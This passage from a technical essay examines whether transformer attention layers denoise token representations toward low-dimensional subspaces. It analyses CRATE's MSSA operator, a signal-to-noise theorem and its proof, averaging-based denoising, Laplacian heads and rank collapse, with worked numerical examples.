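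Yu and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and write that for one token, with suitable constants, MSSA becomes the ideal denoiser with "one minor difference". MSSA combines the heads linearly, whereas the ideal step combines them as a mixture of experts, with weights that depend on the token. This difference does not seem minor, because for noise inside the subspaces, those weights do all of the denoising, and without them the formula returns its input. In a footnote, Yu and colleagues suggest trying such weights in a network but leave this to future work.

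In MSSA, the other tokens have to supply the missing selection. Whether they do depends on which tokens they are, as the same token at (2, 0.5) shows:

| Operation | Other token in the set | Output | Horizontal part divided by vertical part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal step | makes no difference | (1.95, 0.01) | 170 |
| MSSA | none | (2, 0.5) | 4 |
| MSSA | (2, −0.5) | (2, 0.12) | 16 |
| MSSA | (0.5, 2) | (1.93, 1.52) | 1.3 |

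If the neighbour belongs to the same axis as the first token but has opposite noise, the vertical head averages 0.5 and −0.5, which mostly cancel. After the skip connection, the first token's signal-to-noise ratio rises from 4 to 6.4. If the neighbour belongs to the vertical axis instead, its signal enters the first token as noise, and the ratio falls from 4 to 1.9.

Such accidents happen easily in two dimensions. MSSA does better in a larger example, such as Definition 1 with 1,000 tokens, five perpendicular subspaces of 64 dimensions and $\delta = 0.5$. A typical token's dot product with itself is 64 in the head for its own subspace and 16 in each of the others. CRATE's code divides these by the square root of 64, as ordinary attention does, although the derivation has no such factor. The results are 8 and 2, which the softmax exponentiates to about 3,000 and 7. In either kind of head,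 the other 999 tokens together add roughly 1,000 to the softmax's denominator. By this rough calculation, the head for the token's own subspace returns about 70% of its signal. Each of the other heads returns an average over mostly unrelated tokens, which keeps less than a tenth of the token's noise.

So attention can approximate the missing selection if there are many tokens and the scores are scaled correctly. Without the division, the wrong heads in this example would return nearly all of the noise. In Wang and colleagues' theorem, a threshold applied after the softmax makes the selection, but their trained networks don't have this threshold.

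In a language model, the first token of a text has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it is always in the one-token case. If MSSA does the denoising, with the output bases as derived, it needs other tokens to work, so the first few tokens should benefit much less than later ones.

### The free output matrix in CRATE

The CRATE networks that Yu and colleagues tested also depart from the derived operator by replacing the output bases $[U_1, \dots, U_K]$ with a matrix $W$ that training can set freely. In their first paper, they say they did this to simplify implementation, and in their longer paper they say it makes training much faster.

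CRATE-Base reached 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, with the free matrix, but only 63.3% with the derived bases restored. Restoring them removes roughly a third of each layer's parameters, but size can't explain the whole gap, since the much smaller CRATE-Tiny reached 66.7% with a free matrix. Longer training might narrow the gap if the free matrix mainly speeds up training, but the comparison doesn't test this.

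With a free $W$, head $k$ still compares tokens by their coordinates in subspace $k$, but its output can point anywhere in the representation space, so the derivation no longer guarantees that the step moves a token toward its subspace. $W$ also can't select the right head for each token, because it is the same for all of them. If it gives the horizontal head more weight, it does so for every token, even those for which the vertical head should get more weight.

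The code doesn't force the columns of $U_k$ to be orthonormal either. After rescaling every column to length one, Yu and colleagues found that the learned subspaces were nearly perpendicular to one another, increasingly so in later layers. But the original lengths still affect the network, because longer columns give larger dot products and more uneven attention weights. The column lengths could serve as a substitute for the noise level, which appears in the ideal step but not in MSSA.

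### Networks that select subspaces explicitly

*Token Statistics Transformer* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) puts the softmax over subspaces into a trained network, ToST. ToST scores each subspace by the squared length of the token's projection onto it, as the ideal step does, but uses a learned number in place of the noise level. The resulting weights determine how much each head contributes to the token's update. In a later layer of an image model, the weights grouped a picture's foreground patches into the same subspace, which suggests that they are meaningful.

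However, each head changes a token differently. It measures how strongly the tokens of its group vary along each direction of $U_k$, then subtracts part of the token, mostly along the weak directions. In the derivation, $U_k$ covers the whole space, so the weak directions include everything outside the group's subspace. To save computation, the network uses smaller matrices, so a head can change only the part of a token inside its own subspace. If the token has noise in another subspace, only that subspace's head can reduce it, and that head has little weight for this token. ToST therefore selects among subspaces as the ideal step does, but does not project the token onto the selected one.

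In *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue that ToST outperforms CRATE because it tracks which subspace each token belongs to. ToST reached 77.9% on ImageNet with 22.6 million parameters, while CRATE-Base reached 70.8% with 22.8 million. But ToST also takes most of its other parts from a different image transformer, and no experiment removes the membership weights alone.

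Their own network computes the weights from the token with a separate learned matrix instead of from the projections. ImageNet accuracy rose from 65.4% with ToST to 66.9% in a small model, and from 77.9% to 79.0% in a larger one. Both networks have membership weights, so the comparison can't show that such weights are necessary. In the published code, each head gets its own weight between 0 and 1, so a token's weights no longer have to sum to 1 across heads, and a further step chooses a few heads for the whole image. Accuracy rose even though these weights depart from the softmax in the ideal step. The new network also adds position information when it computes the weights, which could account for some of the gain.

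Liu and colleagues extend the argument to gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by a learned factor that depends on the token. They derive one form of gated attention as a special case of their operator and conclude that the gates work by selecting subspaces. Such a gate could select subspaces for each token, which MSSA's fixed sum over heads cannot do. But the derivation only relates the two formulas, after dropping the membership weights from one of them. Stronger evidence would be a measurement showing that the gates in a trained model are largest for the head in which the token's projection is longest.

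## What many layers do to the signal-to-noise ratio

A single attention step may improve a token's SNR only slightly, but a deep network repeats the step dozens of times. Wang and colleagues proved that, under their model of the data, every layer improves the SNR by the same factor, so small gains compound. This theorem is the main mathematical support for the account. In the proof, however, the SNR improves because the signal grows, without any reduction in the noise.

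### The theorem

Theorem 1 applies to tokens that follow Definition 1, with $K$ perpendicular subspaces of $p$ dimensions each and $N$ tokens split evenly among them. Each layer adds $\eta$ times the MSSA output to the tokens, and every layer uses the same bases $U_k$. The attention differs from ordinary attention in one respect. After the softmax, a threshold function replaces every weight above $\tau$ with $\tau$ itself and every other weight with zero. Then, with high probability,

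$$\mathrm{SNR}\big(Z_k^{(l+1)}\big) \;=\; (1 + \eta\tau)\,\mathrm{SNR}\big(Z_k^{(l)}\big)$$

for every group $k$ and every layer $l$. The theorem requires a sufficiently large $N$ and, up to constant factors,

$$p \gtrsim \log N, \qquad \delta \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\log N}{p}}, \qquad \frac{1}{2} < \tau \le \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-9p/32}} .$$

The upper limit on $\tau$ is very close to 1 unless the subspaces are small, so a layer multiplies the SNR by a factor between $1 + \eta/2$ and almost $1 + \eta$.

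The paper's abstract describes this as improvement at a "linear rate with respect to the number of layers". In optimisation, a linear rate means that each step changes the error by a constant factor, so the SNR here grows geometrically. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.6$, the factor is 1.3. If the SNR starts at 2.5, twelve layers raise it to $2.5 \times 1.3^{12}$, or about 58. If every layer added the same 0.75 as the first, it would reach only 11.5. The noise's share of a token's squared length, $1/(1+\mathrm{SNR}^2)$, falls from about 14% to 0.03% over the twelve layers of geometric growth.

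### How the proof works

The proof treats each head separately. By Lemma 3, thresholding the attention weights in head $k$ leaves each token of group $k$ with a weight of $\tau$ on itself and sets all other weights to zero.

In the head for a token's own subspace, the token's score with itself is $\lVert a_i \rVert^2$, which is close to $p$. Its score with another token of the same group is the dot product of two independent random vectors, which is typically around $\sqrt{p}$ and rarely more than a few times that. If $p$ is large compared with $\log N$, this gap is large enough that nearly all the softmax weight goes to the token itself. The threshold then cuts this weight to exactly $\tau$, which is why the theorem states an equality rather than an inequality.

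In the head for a different subspace, the same token's coordinates are pure noise, and its score with itself is only about $\delta^2 p$. Some token that belongs to this subspace will, by chance, point in a similar direction and get a higher score, so the first token's weight on itself stays below one half. With enough tokens, no other token gets more than half the weight either, so every weight falls below the threshold and the head returns zero.

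Adding up the heads leaves $\tau U_k a_i$, a shortened copy of the token's own signal. The skip connection adds $\eta$ times this to the token, and repeating the step gives equation 35 of the paper, which for a single token reads

$$z_i^{(l)} \;=\; (1 + \eta\tau)^l\, U_k a_i \;+\; \sum_{j \neq k} U_j e_{i,j} .$$

The noise term is the same at every layer. Dividing the length of the first term by the length of the second gives the theorem.

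No content passes between tokens in this regime. The other tokens matter only because their scores keep the wrong heads from responding. Softmax weights sum to one, so at most one can exceed a half, and a head with threshold $\tau > 1/2$ can never average over several tokens, whatever the data. The theorem therefore doesn't cover denoising by pooling similar tokens, which is how one might expect attention to do it.

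Raising a token's SNR still requires other tokens to compete with it. The theorem lets every token attend to every other, but the first token in a language model can attend only to itself. As in the one-token case, all of its heads would respond, and its SNR would stay the same.

### Amplification without removal

In the twelve-layer example, the signal becomes 23 times as long and the noise keeps its original length. Wang and colleagues call this denoising, and it is by their measure, the SNR, which rises when the signal grows relative to the noise. But the last layer still contains all of the original noise, and someone who knew the bases could reverse every step and recover the input exactly.

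Amplifying the signal instead of removing the noise may be an advantage if some of the "noise" is information that later layers need. A layer that projects a token onto one subspace destroys everything outside it, whereas an amplifying layer only makes the rest relatively smaller, so a later layer could still read it with larger weights. Amplification also preserves the token's position within its own subspace, because it stretches every direction there equally.

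A step that removes noise can stop improving the estimate when a network repeats it. In *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026) studied clusters with the same covariance but different centres. They found that two softmax heads can exactly reproduce the best possible denoiser, but that repeating the same map did not keep improving the estimate. If the two centres were too close together, every input collapsed to the midpoint between them. If they were far enough apart, the inputs gathered into clusters.

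Theorem 1 doesn't explain why a network should be deep, though. Twelve layers with $\eta\tau = 0.3$ multiply the SNR by 23.3, and so does one layer with $\eta\tau = 22.3$. The theorem doesn't limit $\eta$ or penalise large steps. Small steps might be better in a real network, for example because the right subspaces aren't known at the start, but the theorem assumes they are.

### A gap at large depth

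A single large step would even be safer, because a gap in the proof gets worse with depth. The proof that the wrong heads return zero requires every competing token to have at most half of the softmax weight. The appendix proves this bound for signals at their original strength but then applies it to signals that earlier layers have amplified.

Amplification makes the softmax weights more uneven. Suppose a token's noise in some wrong head has scores of 1.0 and 0.8 with the two signals that match it best. After those signals grow 23-fold, the scores are 23 and 18.4, and the first signal gets about 100 times the weight of the second. With enough layers, one signal gets nearly all the weight and passes the threshold. The head then copies it into a token from a different group, where it counts as noise.

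The damage could be large. If there are five subspaces and this happens in all four wrong heads at once, with $\eta\tau = 0.3$, each wrong head adds noise 0.3 times as long as the current signal. The four additions are perpendicular, so they combine to 0.6 times the signal's length, while the signal grows by a factor of 1.3. The SNR falls to about 2.2 in a single layer, below the 2.5 it started from.

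Assuming less noise can repair the proof for any fixed number of layers. If we bound the scores as the appendix does, twelve layers with a factor of 1.3 would need $\delta$ to be at least 13 times smaller than the appendix's limit. But geometric improvement can't continue indefinitely for a fixed set of tokens.

### What normalisation changes

Layer normalisation discards a token's length, so amplifying the signal acts more like removing the noise. In a token of length 1, the noise component has length 0.37 at an SNR of 2.5 and 0.017 at an SNR of 58.

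Theorem 1 does not include normalisation, and Buchanan and colleagues write that the attention-only transformer uses it only for language tasks. For those tasks, normalisation comes before the attention step, so it rescales the attention's input but not the residual stream. If the input tokens always have the same length, the attention output has about the same size in every layer, and the signal in the residual stream grows by a roughly constant amount per layer instead of a constant factor.

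The table compares the two cases, assuming that the heads select tokens as in the proof and that the first layer multiplies the SNR by 1.3 in both.

| Layers | SNR under the theorem | Share of noise | SNR with normalisation before attention | Share of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 14% | 2.5 | 14% |
| 4 | 7.1 | 1.9% | 5.6 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 20 | 0.24% | 8.8 | 1.3% |
| 12 | 58 | 0.03% | 12 | 0.7% |

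So in the language models, the signal-to-noise ratio would grow by a roughly constant amount with each layer, unless training made the later layers write larger updates. But normalisation would protect against the failure at large depth. It keeps the signals that attention compares at a fixed size while the noise it compares them with shrinks, which leaves less noise for the wrong heads to respond to.

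Without normalisation, the tokens also grow steadily longer, which raises their coding rate even as their SNR improves.

### How far the conditions are from real networks

Theorem 1 states its conditions up to constants, and the appendix supplies the constants. The proof needs

$$p \ge 64\left(\sqrt{\log N} + 1\right)^2, \qquad \delta \le \frac{1}{8}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{p}}, \qquad N \ge 8\pi K^2 \log^3 N .$$

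Putting the lower limit on $p$ into the condition on $\delta$ shows that $\delta$ must be below 1/64, or about 0.016, for any number of tokens. With five subspaces, the SNR would then start above 32, so noise would make up less than 0.1% of a token's squared length, leaving very little to remove. Under these constants, a starting SNR of 2.5 is possible only with more than 650 subspaces.

Wang and colleagues' smallest MSSA language model has 16 heads of about 64 dimensions each and processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time. For that many tokens, the condition on $p$ requires 845 dimensions per subspace. The model falls further short of the condition on $N$, which requires about 33 million tokens for 16 subspaces. With that many tokens, the condition on $p$ would require about 1,700 dimensions per subspace.

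These constants aren't optimised, and the mechanism probably works well outside them. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens in five subspaces of 64 dimensions, a typical token's score with itself in the head for its own subspace is 64, well above the score of about 22 for its closest competitor. The behaviour of the wrong heads depends on the noise level. At $\delta = 0.2$, a token's weight on itself in these heads is below 1%, and they return zero for nearly all tokens. At $\delta = 0.5$, the weight is above 90%. If $\tau$ is below that weight, the wrong heads respond just as the right one does, and the layer stretches signal and noise alike.

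The assumption of known, fixed bases is harder to relax, because each layer of a trained network learns its own. Suppose a layer removes all the noise relative to its own subspace, but every direction of the next layer's subspace is tilted by 10 degrees. The token's SNR relative to the new subspace is then only 5.7. An SNR of 58 after twelve layers would require the subspaces to agree to within about one degree. The theorem does not establish whether training finds the right subspaces or keeps them aligned from layer to layer.

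### The simulation and plain softmax

Wang and colleagues use a simulation to connect the theorem to their trained networks, which lack the threshold. They sampled tokens from Definition 1 at noise levels of 0.2 and 0.5, applied the attention step repeatedly, and plotted the SNR at each layer. They report that the results support the theorem well. Buchanan and colleagues say the simulation used the actual MSSA operator, while the theorem covers a slightly modified version.

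Both noise levels are more than ten times the limit in the proof, so the simulation is useful evidence about noise levels the proof doesn't cover. But the bases are still given in advance and the data still follow Definition 1, so the simulation only tests whether the algorithm works on ideal data. It doesn't test whether a trained transformer runs the algorithm.

How well plain softmax does also depends on the setting. Gabet and colleagues derived what a softmax head returns when it attends to a very large number of tokens from a mixture of Gaussians. For a single Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $\Gamma$, a head that scores tokens by their dot product with the query $z$ returns $m + \Gamma z$. For a mixture, it returns an average of such terms, with weights that depend on the query.

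All the Gaussians in Definition 1 have mean zero, so only the terms $\Gamma z$ remain. In each head, these are scaled copies of the token's own coordinates, so a wrong head returns some of the token's noise. The softmax gives more weight to tokens that happen to point the same way as the noise, and their average points that way too.

Applying the formula to five subspaces of 64 dimensions shows how much the threshold contributes. At $\delta = 0.2$, the right head returns nearly all of the signal, and each wrong head returns about 48% of the noise. With $\eta = 0.5$, the first layer then multiplies the SNR by about 1.2, while the theorem gives a factor of at least 1.25. At $\delta = 0.5$, the wrong heads return 99% of the noise, and the SNR hardly changes.

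Softmax attention therefore doesn't always improve the SNR at the higher noise level. The result depends on the dimension, the number of tokens and the scaling of the scores. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{p}$ suppresses the wrong heads in the example with 1,000 tokens. But it also weakens the right head, which loses most of its response when the attention weight is spread over many thousands of tokens.

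### Amplification and erasure in language models

In the theorem, every layer adds a positive multiple of the token's signal, so its update should point in nearly the same direction as the token representation. Researchers can check this in ordinary models without knowing the subspaces by measuring the cosine similarity between the update and the token, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. At an SNR of 2.5, the similarity is 0.93 for an update that only amplifies the signal and −0.37 for one that only subtracts noise.

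*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured this similarity in trained language models. It was near zero in the first layer and mostly negative in the rest of the first half of the network. The paper interprets the negative values as layers erasing features from the residual stream. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found a similar pattern across model sizes, with a sharp change near the middle of the network. Layers after that point mostly strengthened what was already in the residual stream.

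Under the theorem, successive layers push in the same direction. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), adjacent layers in some models instead write partly opposing vectors throughout the first two thirds of the network, though other models don't show this pattern.

Pure amplification is therefore a poor description of the first half of these networks, though it might fit the second half better. The negative similarities are equally consistent with layers that remove noise and layers that delete useful information after the network has used it, because a cosine with the whole representation can't distinguish the two.

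## Denoising by averaging over similar tokens, and its limits

An attention head can reduce the noise in a token by giving it a weighted average of similar tokens, whose independent errors partly cancel. Theorem 1 doesn't involve this averaging, since each layer only amplifies a token's own signal. How well averaging works depends on what the similar tokens have in common. If a network repeats it too often, the differences between tokens disappear along with the noise.

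### What survives an average

Suppose $m$ tokens share a centre $c$, and token $i$ also has independent noise $e_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. Their mean is

$$\bar z \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (c + e_i) \;=\; c + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i .$$

The sum of the noise terms has variance $m\sigma^2$, and dividing by $m$ divides the variance by $m^2$, so the noise in the mean has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Averaging 16 tokens therefore cuts the noise to a quarter of its length and, because the centre stays the same, makes the SNR four times as high.

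Under Definition 1, the tokens of a group share a subspace but have no common centre other than the origin, because their coordinates within the subspace are independent and have mean zero. In the mean of 16 such tokens, the signal variance falls from 1 to 1/16 and the noise variance from $\delta^2$ to $\delta^2/16$, so the SNR stays the same.

Averaging can still help if attention gives more weight to tokens with similar coordinates. By the formula of Gabet and colleagues, when the surrounding tokens follow a single zero-mean Gaussian with covariance $\Gamma$, a head that compares whole representations maps a token $z$ to $\Gamma z$. It therefore multiplies each coordinate of the token by the variance of the surrounding tokens in that direction. If that variance is 1 inside a subspace and 0.04 outside, the head keeps the part of the token inside the subspace and shrinks the part outside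 to 4% of its size.

For several zero-mean groups, the same head returns

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\, \Gamma_k z, \qquad \alpha_k = \operatorname{softmax}_k\left(\log \pi_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\, z^\top \Gamma_k z\right),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of tokens in group $k$. Under Definition 1, the score $z^\top \Gamma_k z$ is highest for the subspace in which the token's projection is longest. The softmax over tokens thus turns into a softmax over subspaces, much like the one in the ideal denoising step. MSSA lacks this selection. With five perpendicular subspaces of 64 dimensions and $\delta = 0.2$, a head that compares whole representations would raise the SNR from 2.5 to about 62 in one step.

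However, the formula assumes that some tokens closely resemble the query, and such tokens are extremely rare in 64 dimensions. By a rough count, the head would need more than $10^{13}$ tokens. Weaker scores reduce this number but make the choice of subspace less sharp. A typical head also compares tokens in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so the comparison leaves out part of the representation.

### Reading the subspace from clean tokens

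*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) trains a single attention layer to clean one noisy token, given many clean tokens from the same distribution. In one task, every prompt uses a new random 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-dimensional space, so the network can't store the subspace in its weights. Each prompt has 500 clean tokens. The signal variance is 2 and the noise variance is 1.

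The best possible estimate projects the noisy token onto the subspace and shrinks the result to two thirds. Its expected squared error is about 5.3, compared with 16 for leaving the token as it is. The clean tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$ contain everything needed to compute this estimate for a noisy token $\tilde x$:

$$\hat x \;=\; \frac{1}{(\sigma_0^2 + \sigma^2)\,L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} x_t\, (x_t \cdot \tilde x) ,$$

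where $\sigma_0^2$ is the signal variance and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. A clean token that points away from $\tilde x$ gets a negative weight, which flips it, so its contribution adds to the others instead of cancelling them. That is how a signal with mean zero survives the average.

This is linear attention, which uses the dot products as weights without a softmax. Training converged to nearly the same solution. The learned matrices were close to multiples of the identity, and the product of their scales was 0.327, compared with a theoretical value of 1/3. Softmax attention did about as well by learning small query-key weights and large value weights. The small query-key weights make the softmax almost uniform, with slightly more weight on similar tokens, and the large value weights amplify that difference.

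The trained layer denoises toward a subspace that appears nowhere in its parameters. CRATE and the attention-only transformer instead learn fixed bases $U_k$. If an ordinary transformer denoised the way Smart, Bietti and Sengupta describe, a search of its weight matrices could miss the subspaces it denoises toward.

They also tested tokens on spheres and in clusters, where softmax attention came close to the best possible error. They proved that its error approaches this optimum as the number of clean tokens grows, if all clean tokens in a prompt have the same length.

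The same calculation links attention to associative memory, a type of network that stores patterns as the low points of an energy function and retrieves one by moving downhill. With the clean tokens as stored patterns, the energy of a state $s$ is

$$E(s) \;=\; \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert s \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{t} e^{\beta\, x_t \cdot s} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the scale of the value matrix and $\beta$ the scale of the scores. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ from the noisy token produces exactly the output of the attention layer. Associative memories usually repeat the step until the state stops moving, but here that can make the estimate worse. The final state may be a low point far from the clean token, and it may no longer depend on where the noisy token started.

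### Averaging when every token is noisy

The account of deep transformers has no supply of clean tokens, since every representation contains noise. Li, Min and Vidal (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Optimal DDPM Denoiser for Multi-Token GMMs*, studied this case with tokens scattered around perpendicular, nonzero centres. Their network is a one-layer, one-head transformer trained to predict the noise in each token, as a diffusion model does. It computes

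$$\text{predicted noise} \;=\; v\,\Big(x_i - \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j\Big),$$

where $v$ is a learned number for each noise level.

Li and colleagues proved that, given enough tokens, dimensions and training steps, gradient descent finds a nearly optimal denoiser. Attention then places almost all of a token's weight on tokens with the same centre and spreads it almost evenly among them. Their average estimates the centre, with a squared error roughly inversely proportional to the number of tokens. In their simulation, each sample had 256 tokens and four centres, or about 64 tokens per centre, and the attention weight on matching tokens rose to nearly 1 during training.

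This is good evidence that a model can learn averaging through training alone, at least when the groups have distinct centres. Li and colleagues also trained a six-layer diffusion transformer on handwritten digits, with fewer examples of the digit 2. Image quality for that digit improved more slowly, as their theory suggests, but they did not test whether the network's attention heads average matching tokens.

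Replacing a token with its group's mean is usually too drastic, because tokens in a group also differ for real reasons. For two clusters whose centres $m_1$ and $m_2$ have equal length, Gabet and colleagues give the best estimate of the clean token as

$$w\, z \;+\; (1 - w) \sum_k \beta_k(z)\, m_k , \qquad w = \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + \xi^2} ,$$

where $\gamma^2$ is the true variance within a cluster, $\xi^2$ is the noise variance, and $\beta_k(z)$ is the probability that the token came from cluster $k$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\xi = 2$, the estimate is 20% the token itself and 80% the average of the centres. The average alone is best only if all the clean tokens in a cluster are identical.

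A single softmax head applies the same value matrix to both terms, so it can match this blend only if $\gamma^2 = \xi^2$. Skip connections remove this restriction by supplying the token separately. Gabet and colleagues constructed a layer with skip connections whose weights depend only on $\gamma$ and $\xi$. The layer obtains the centres from a very long noisy context, so it denoises optimally for any admissible pair.

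### Repeating the average and knowing when to stop

Smart, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes*, gave depth a role in this kind of denoising. Every token is noisy, and each layer moves it part of the way toward the mean of its neighbours:

$$z_i \;\leftarrow\; (1-\eta)\, z_i + \eta \sum_j a_{ij}\, z_j, \qquad a_{ij} \propto e^{-\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2} .$$

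A larger $\beta$ restricts the average to closer neighbours. For noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the averaging should in theory stop after about $\beta\sigma^2/(2\eta)$ layers. As the number of tokens and then $\beta$ go to infinity, the tokens recover the clean distribution. The proof is for a version with small continuous steps and covers every Gaussian, including one that lies entirely in a subspace. The tokens therefore don't need a nonzero centre, as long as attention can find close neighbours.

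With unlimited tokens from a Gaussian, a layer multiplies the coordinates in a direction of variance $v$ by $1 - \eta/(1+\beta v)$. With a true signal variance of 1 inside the subspace, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $\beta = 20$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the recommended depth is five layers. The table shows what happens beyond that depth. Its last column gives the ratio of the typical coordinate size inside the subspace to that outside, which equals the SNR if there are as many directions inside as outside.

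| Layers | Variance inside the subspace | Variance outside | Inside divided by outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.07 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.001 | 28 |
| 20 | 0.33 | about $10^{-9}$ | about 18,000 |
| 30 | 0.01 | about $10^{-15}$ | about 3 million |

After five layers, the variance inside the subspace is almost exactly right. Over the next 25 layers the signal nearly disappears, but the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) keeps rising because the noise shrinks faster. A reader who ranked the representations in the table by SNR alone would therefore choose one with almost no signal left as the best.

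Each layer removes about the same amount of variance from every direction that still has plenty of it, so weaker directions vanish first. After 14 layers, a direction with a true variance of 1 still has 0.6, while one with a true variance of 0.25 has about 0.01. Layer normalisation could correct for uniform shrinkage, but it can't restore the proportions between directions.

Even at the right depth, the refined tokens are good samples of the clean distribution but not the best estimates of the individual clean tokens. Smart, Ganguly and colleagues therefore add a final attention step that uses the original noisy token as the query and the refined tokens as the keys and values. With two clusters in a plane, the error approached the theoretical optimum as they added tokens and layers. To do the same, an ordinary transformer would have to keep a copy of the original token in its residual stream,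 because its later heads compute their queries from the current representation.

The number of tokens is again a serious obstacle, because it has to grow roughly like $\beta^{d/2}$ in $d$ dimensions to keep enough neighbours within reach, and the demonstrations use only one or two dimensions. The noise level must also be supplied separately, because the tokens alone don't determine it. For example, a Gaussian cloud with variance 1.25 could be a signal of variance 1 with noise of variance 0.25, or a signal of variance 0.5 with noise of variance 0.75. In a trained network, the training objective would have to determine how much of the variation to keep.

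### Laplacian heads

An ordinary head adds the average to the token, which moves tokens closer together only indirectly. Suppose two tokens are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a head adds their mean, (1, 0), to each. The distance between them is still 2, but they now point in more similar directions, so normalisation brings them closer.

*The Laplacian Mechanism Improves Transformers by Reshaping Token Geometry* (Zhang and Papyan, 2026) replaces some attention heads with Laplacian heads, which output a token's value vector minus the attention-weighted average of the value vectors. The output matrix can give this difference a negative sign, which moves the token directly toward the average, or a positive sign, which moves it away. The denoiser of Li and colleagues has the same form, a token minus its attention-weighted average.

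Replacing standard attention heads with Laplacian heads adds no parameters, and it improved accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard vision transformer with twelve heads per layer reached 81.5%, and one with three Laplacian heads per layer reached 82.7%. On CIFAR-100, a smaller image test, accuracy rose from 75.1% with no Laplacian heads to 77.0% with all twelve heads Laplacian. A language model with 561 million parameters averaged 27.0% on five benchmarks without Laplacian heads and 30.9% with five of its ten heads replaced.

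Zhang and Papyan also measured a signal-to-noise ratio, which rose faster with depth in the ImageNet models with Laplacian heads. However, they define it differently from Wang and colleagues, as

$$\frac{\lVert \text{mean of all tokens in the image} \rVert}{\text{standard deviation of the tokens around that mean}} .$$

Here the signal is whatever the tokens have in common, and every difference between them counts as noise. That makes sense for image classification, where all patches of an image share one label. It would make less sense for a language model, which has to predict a different next word at each position. The measure would be infinite if all tokens became identical, so its rise shows averaging but gives no information about subspaces.

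The accuracy figures also suggest that more smoothing isn't always better. On ImageNet, tokens became more alike as the number of Laplacian heads increased, but accuracy fell from 82.7% with three heads to 82.3% with twelve. Zhang and Papyan cite earlier work on graph neural networks that explains why smoothing can help or hurt. Averaging within a group removes noise, but averaging across groups mixes them, and smoothing hurts once the mixing outweighs the denoising.

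### Rank collapse without skip connections

Researchers call the harmful extreme over-smoothing, or rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all identical has rank one. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that networks made only of attention layers reach it very quickly. They measured the size $r_l$ of what remains at layer $l$ after subtracting the best common vector from every token, and showed that

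$$r_{l+1} \;\le\; C\, r_l^{\,3} ,$$

where $C$ depends on the weights and the number of heads. With $C = 1$ and a starting value of 0.5, three layers reduce the bound to 0.125, then 0.002, then less than $10^{-8}$.

The cube arises because attention uses the tokens more than once. If all tokens had the same attention weights, they would all receive the same average, and their differences would disappear at once. The weights differ between tokens only through products of two token differences, which contribute $r^2$. These weights then multiply the token differences again, which contributes the third factor of $r$. The bound guarantees collapse only if $C$ or the initial differences are small enough, but Dong and colleagues observed it more widely when they removed the skip connections from three trained language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. The tokens in all three rapidly became alike.

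Skip connections can prevent this collapse because they add each token's own vector back after the averaging. Dong and colleagues showed that, with skip connections, infinitely many settings of the weights keep the differences between tokens from shrinking at any depth. In the simplest setting, the value matrices are zero and attention does nothing, so the result shows that collapse is avoidable but not that useful networks avoid it.

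Feed-forward layers have a weaker effect. They can magnify small differences between tokens, which loosens the bound and can slow the collapse. They did not seem to help in the three language models without skip connections. However, removing those connections also gave the feed-forward layers inputs unlike any they were trained on, so that test may underestimate their effect.

Researchers disagree more about layer normalisation. Dong and colleagues concluded that it plays no role in preventing rank collapse, since rescaling and shifting tokens can't raise the rank. According to Zhang and Papyan, later researchers found that normalisation allows stable states of higher rank, and that sparse attention masks slow the collapse. Others prevented the collapse by rescaling the skip connections or changing the softmax.

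Dong and colleagues also separated the contributions of long and short chains of attention heads in small trained networks. Chains that pass through only one head and skip the remaining layers carried much of the information needed to memorise labels, sort letters or find the outer points of a shape. The outputs of long chains were little better than guesses, so repeated averaging contributed little to these networks' performance.

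### Convergence to points and convergence to subspaces

Skip connections don't always keep tokens apart. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats the layers as continuous time and follows tokens through a one-head attention network with skip connections and the same weights at every layer. The model has no feed-forward layers or normalisation, so token vectors can grow without limit and are rescaled to show where they settle.

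Where the tokens end up depends on the value matrix. If it is the identity, and the query and key matrices meet a positivity condition, the tokens end up at a few corners of a convex shape from almost every starting arrangement. If the value matrix instead has a single largest eigenvalue and it is positive, then under a similar condition the tokens approach at most three parallel hyperplanes, so one coordinate of each token settles on one of at most three values and the others stay free. If several directions share the largest eigenvalue, tokens can cluster at points in those directions and stay free in the rest.

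*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) surveys how tokens move when normalisation keeps them on a sphere. If the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, tokens in three or more dimensions eventually collapse to a single point from almost every starting arrangement, however sharp the attention. They converge exponentially fast if they all start in the same half of the sphere. Random tokens almost always do so when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, as in a 1,024-dimensional model that processes up to 1,024 tokens.

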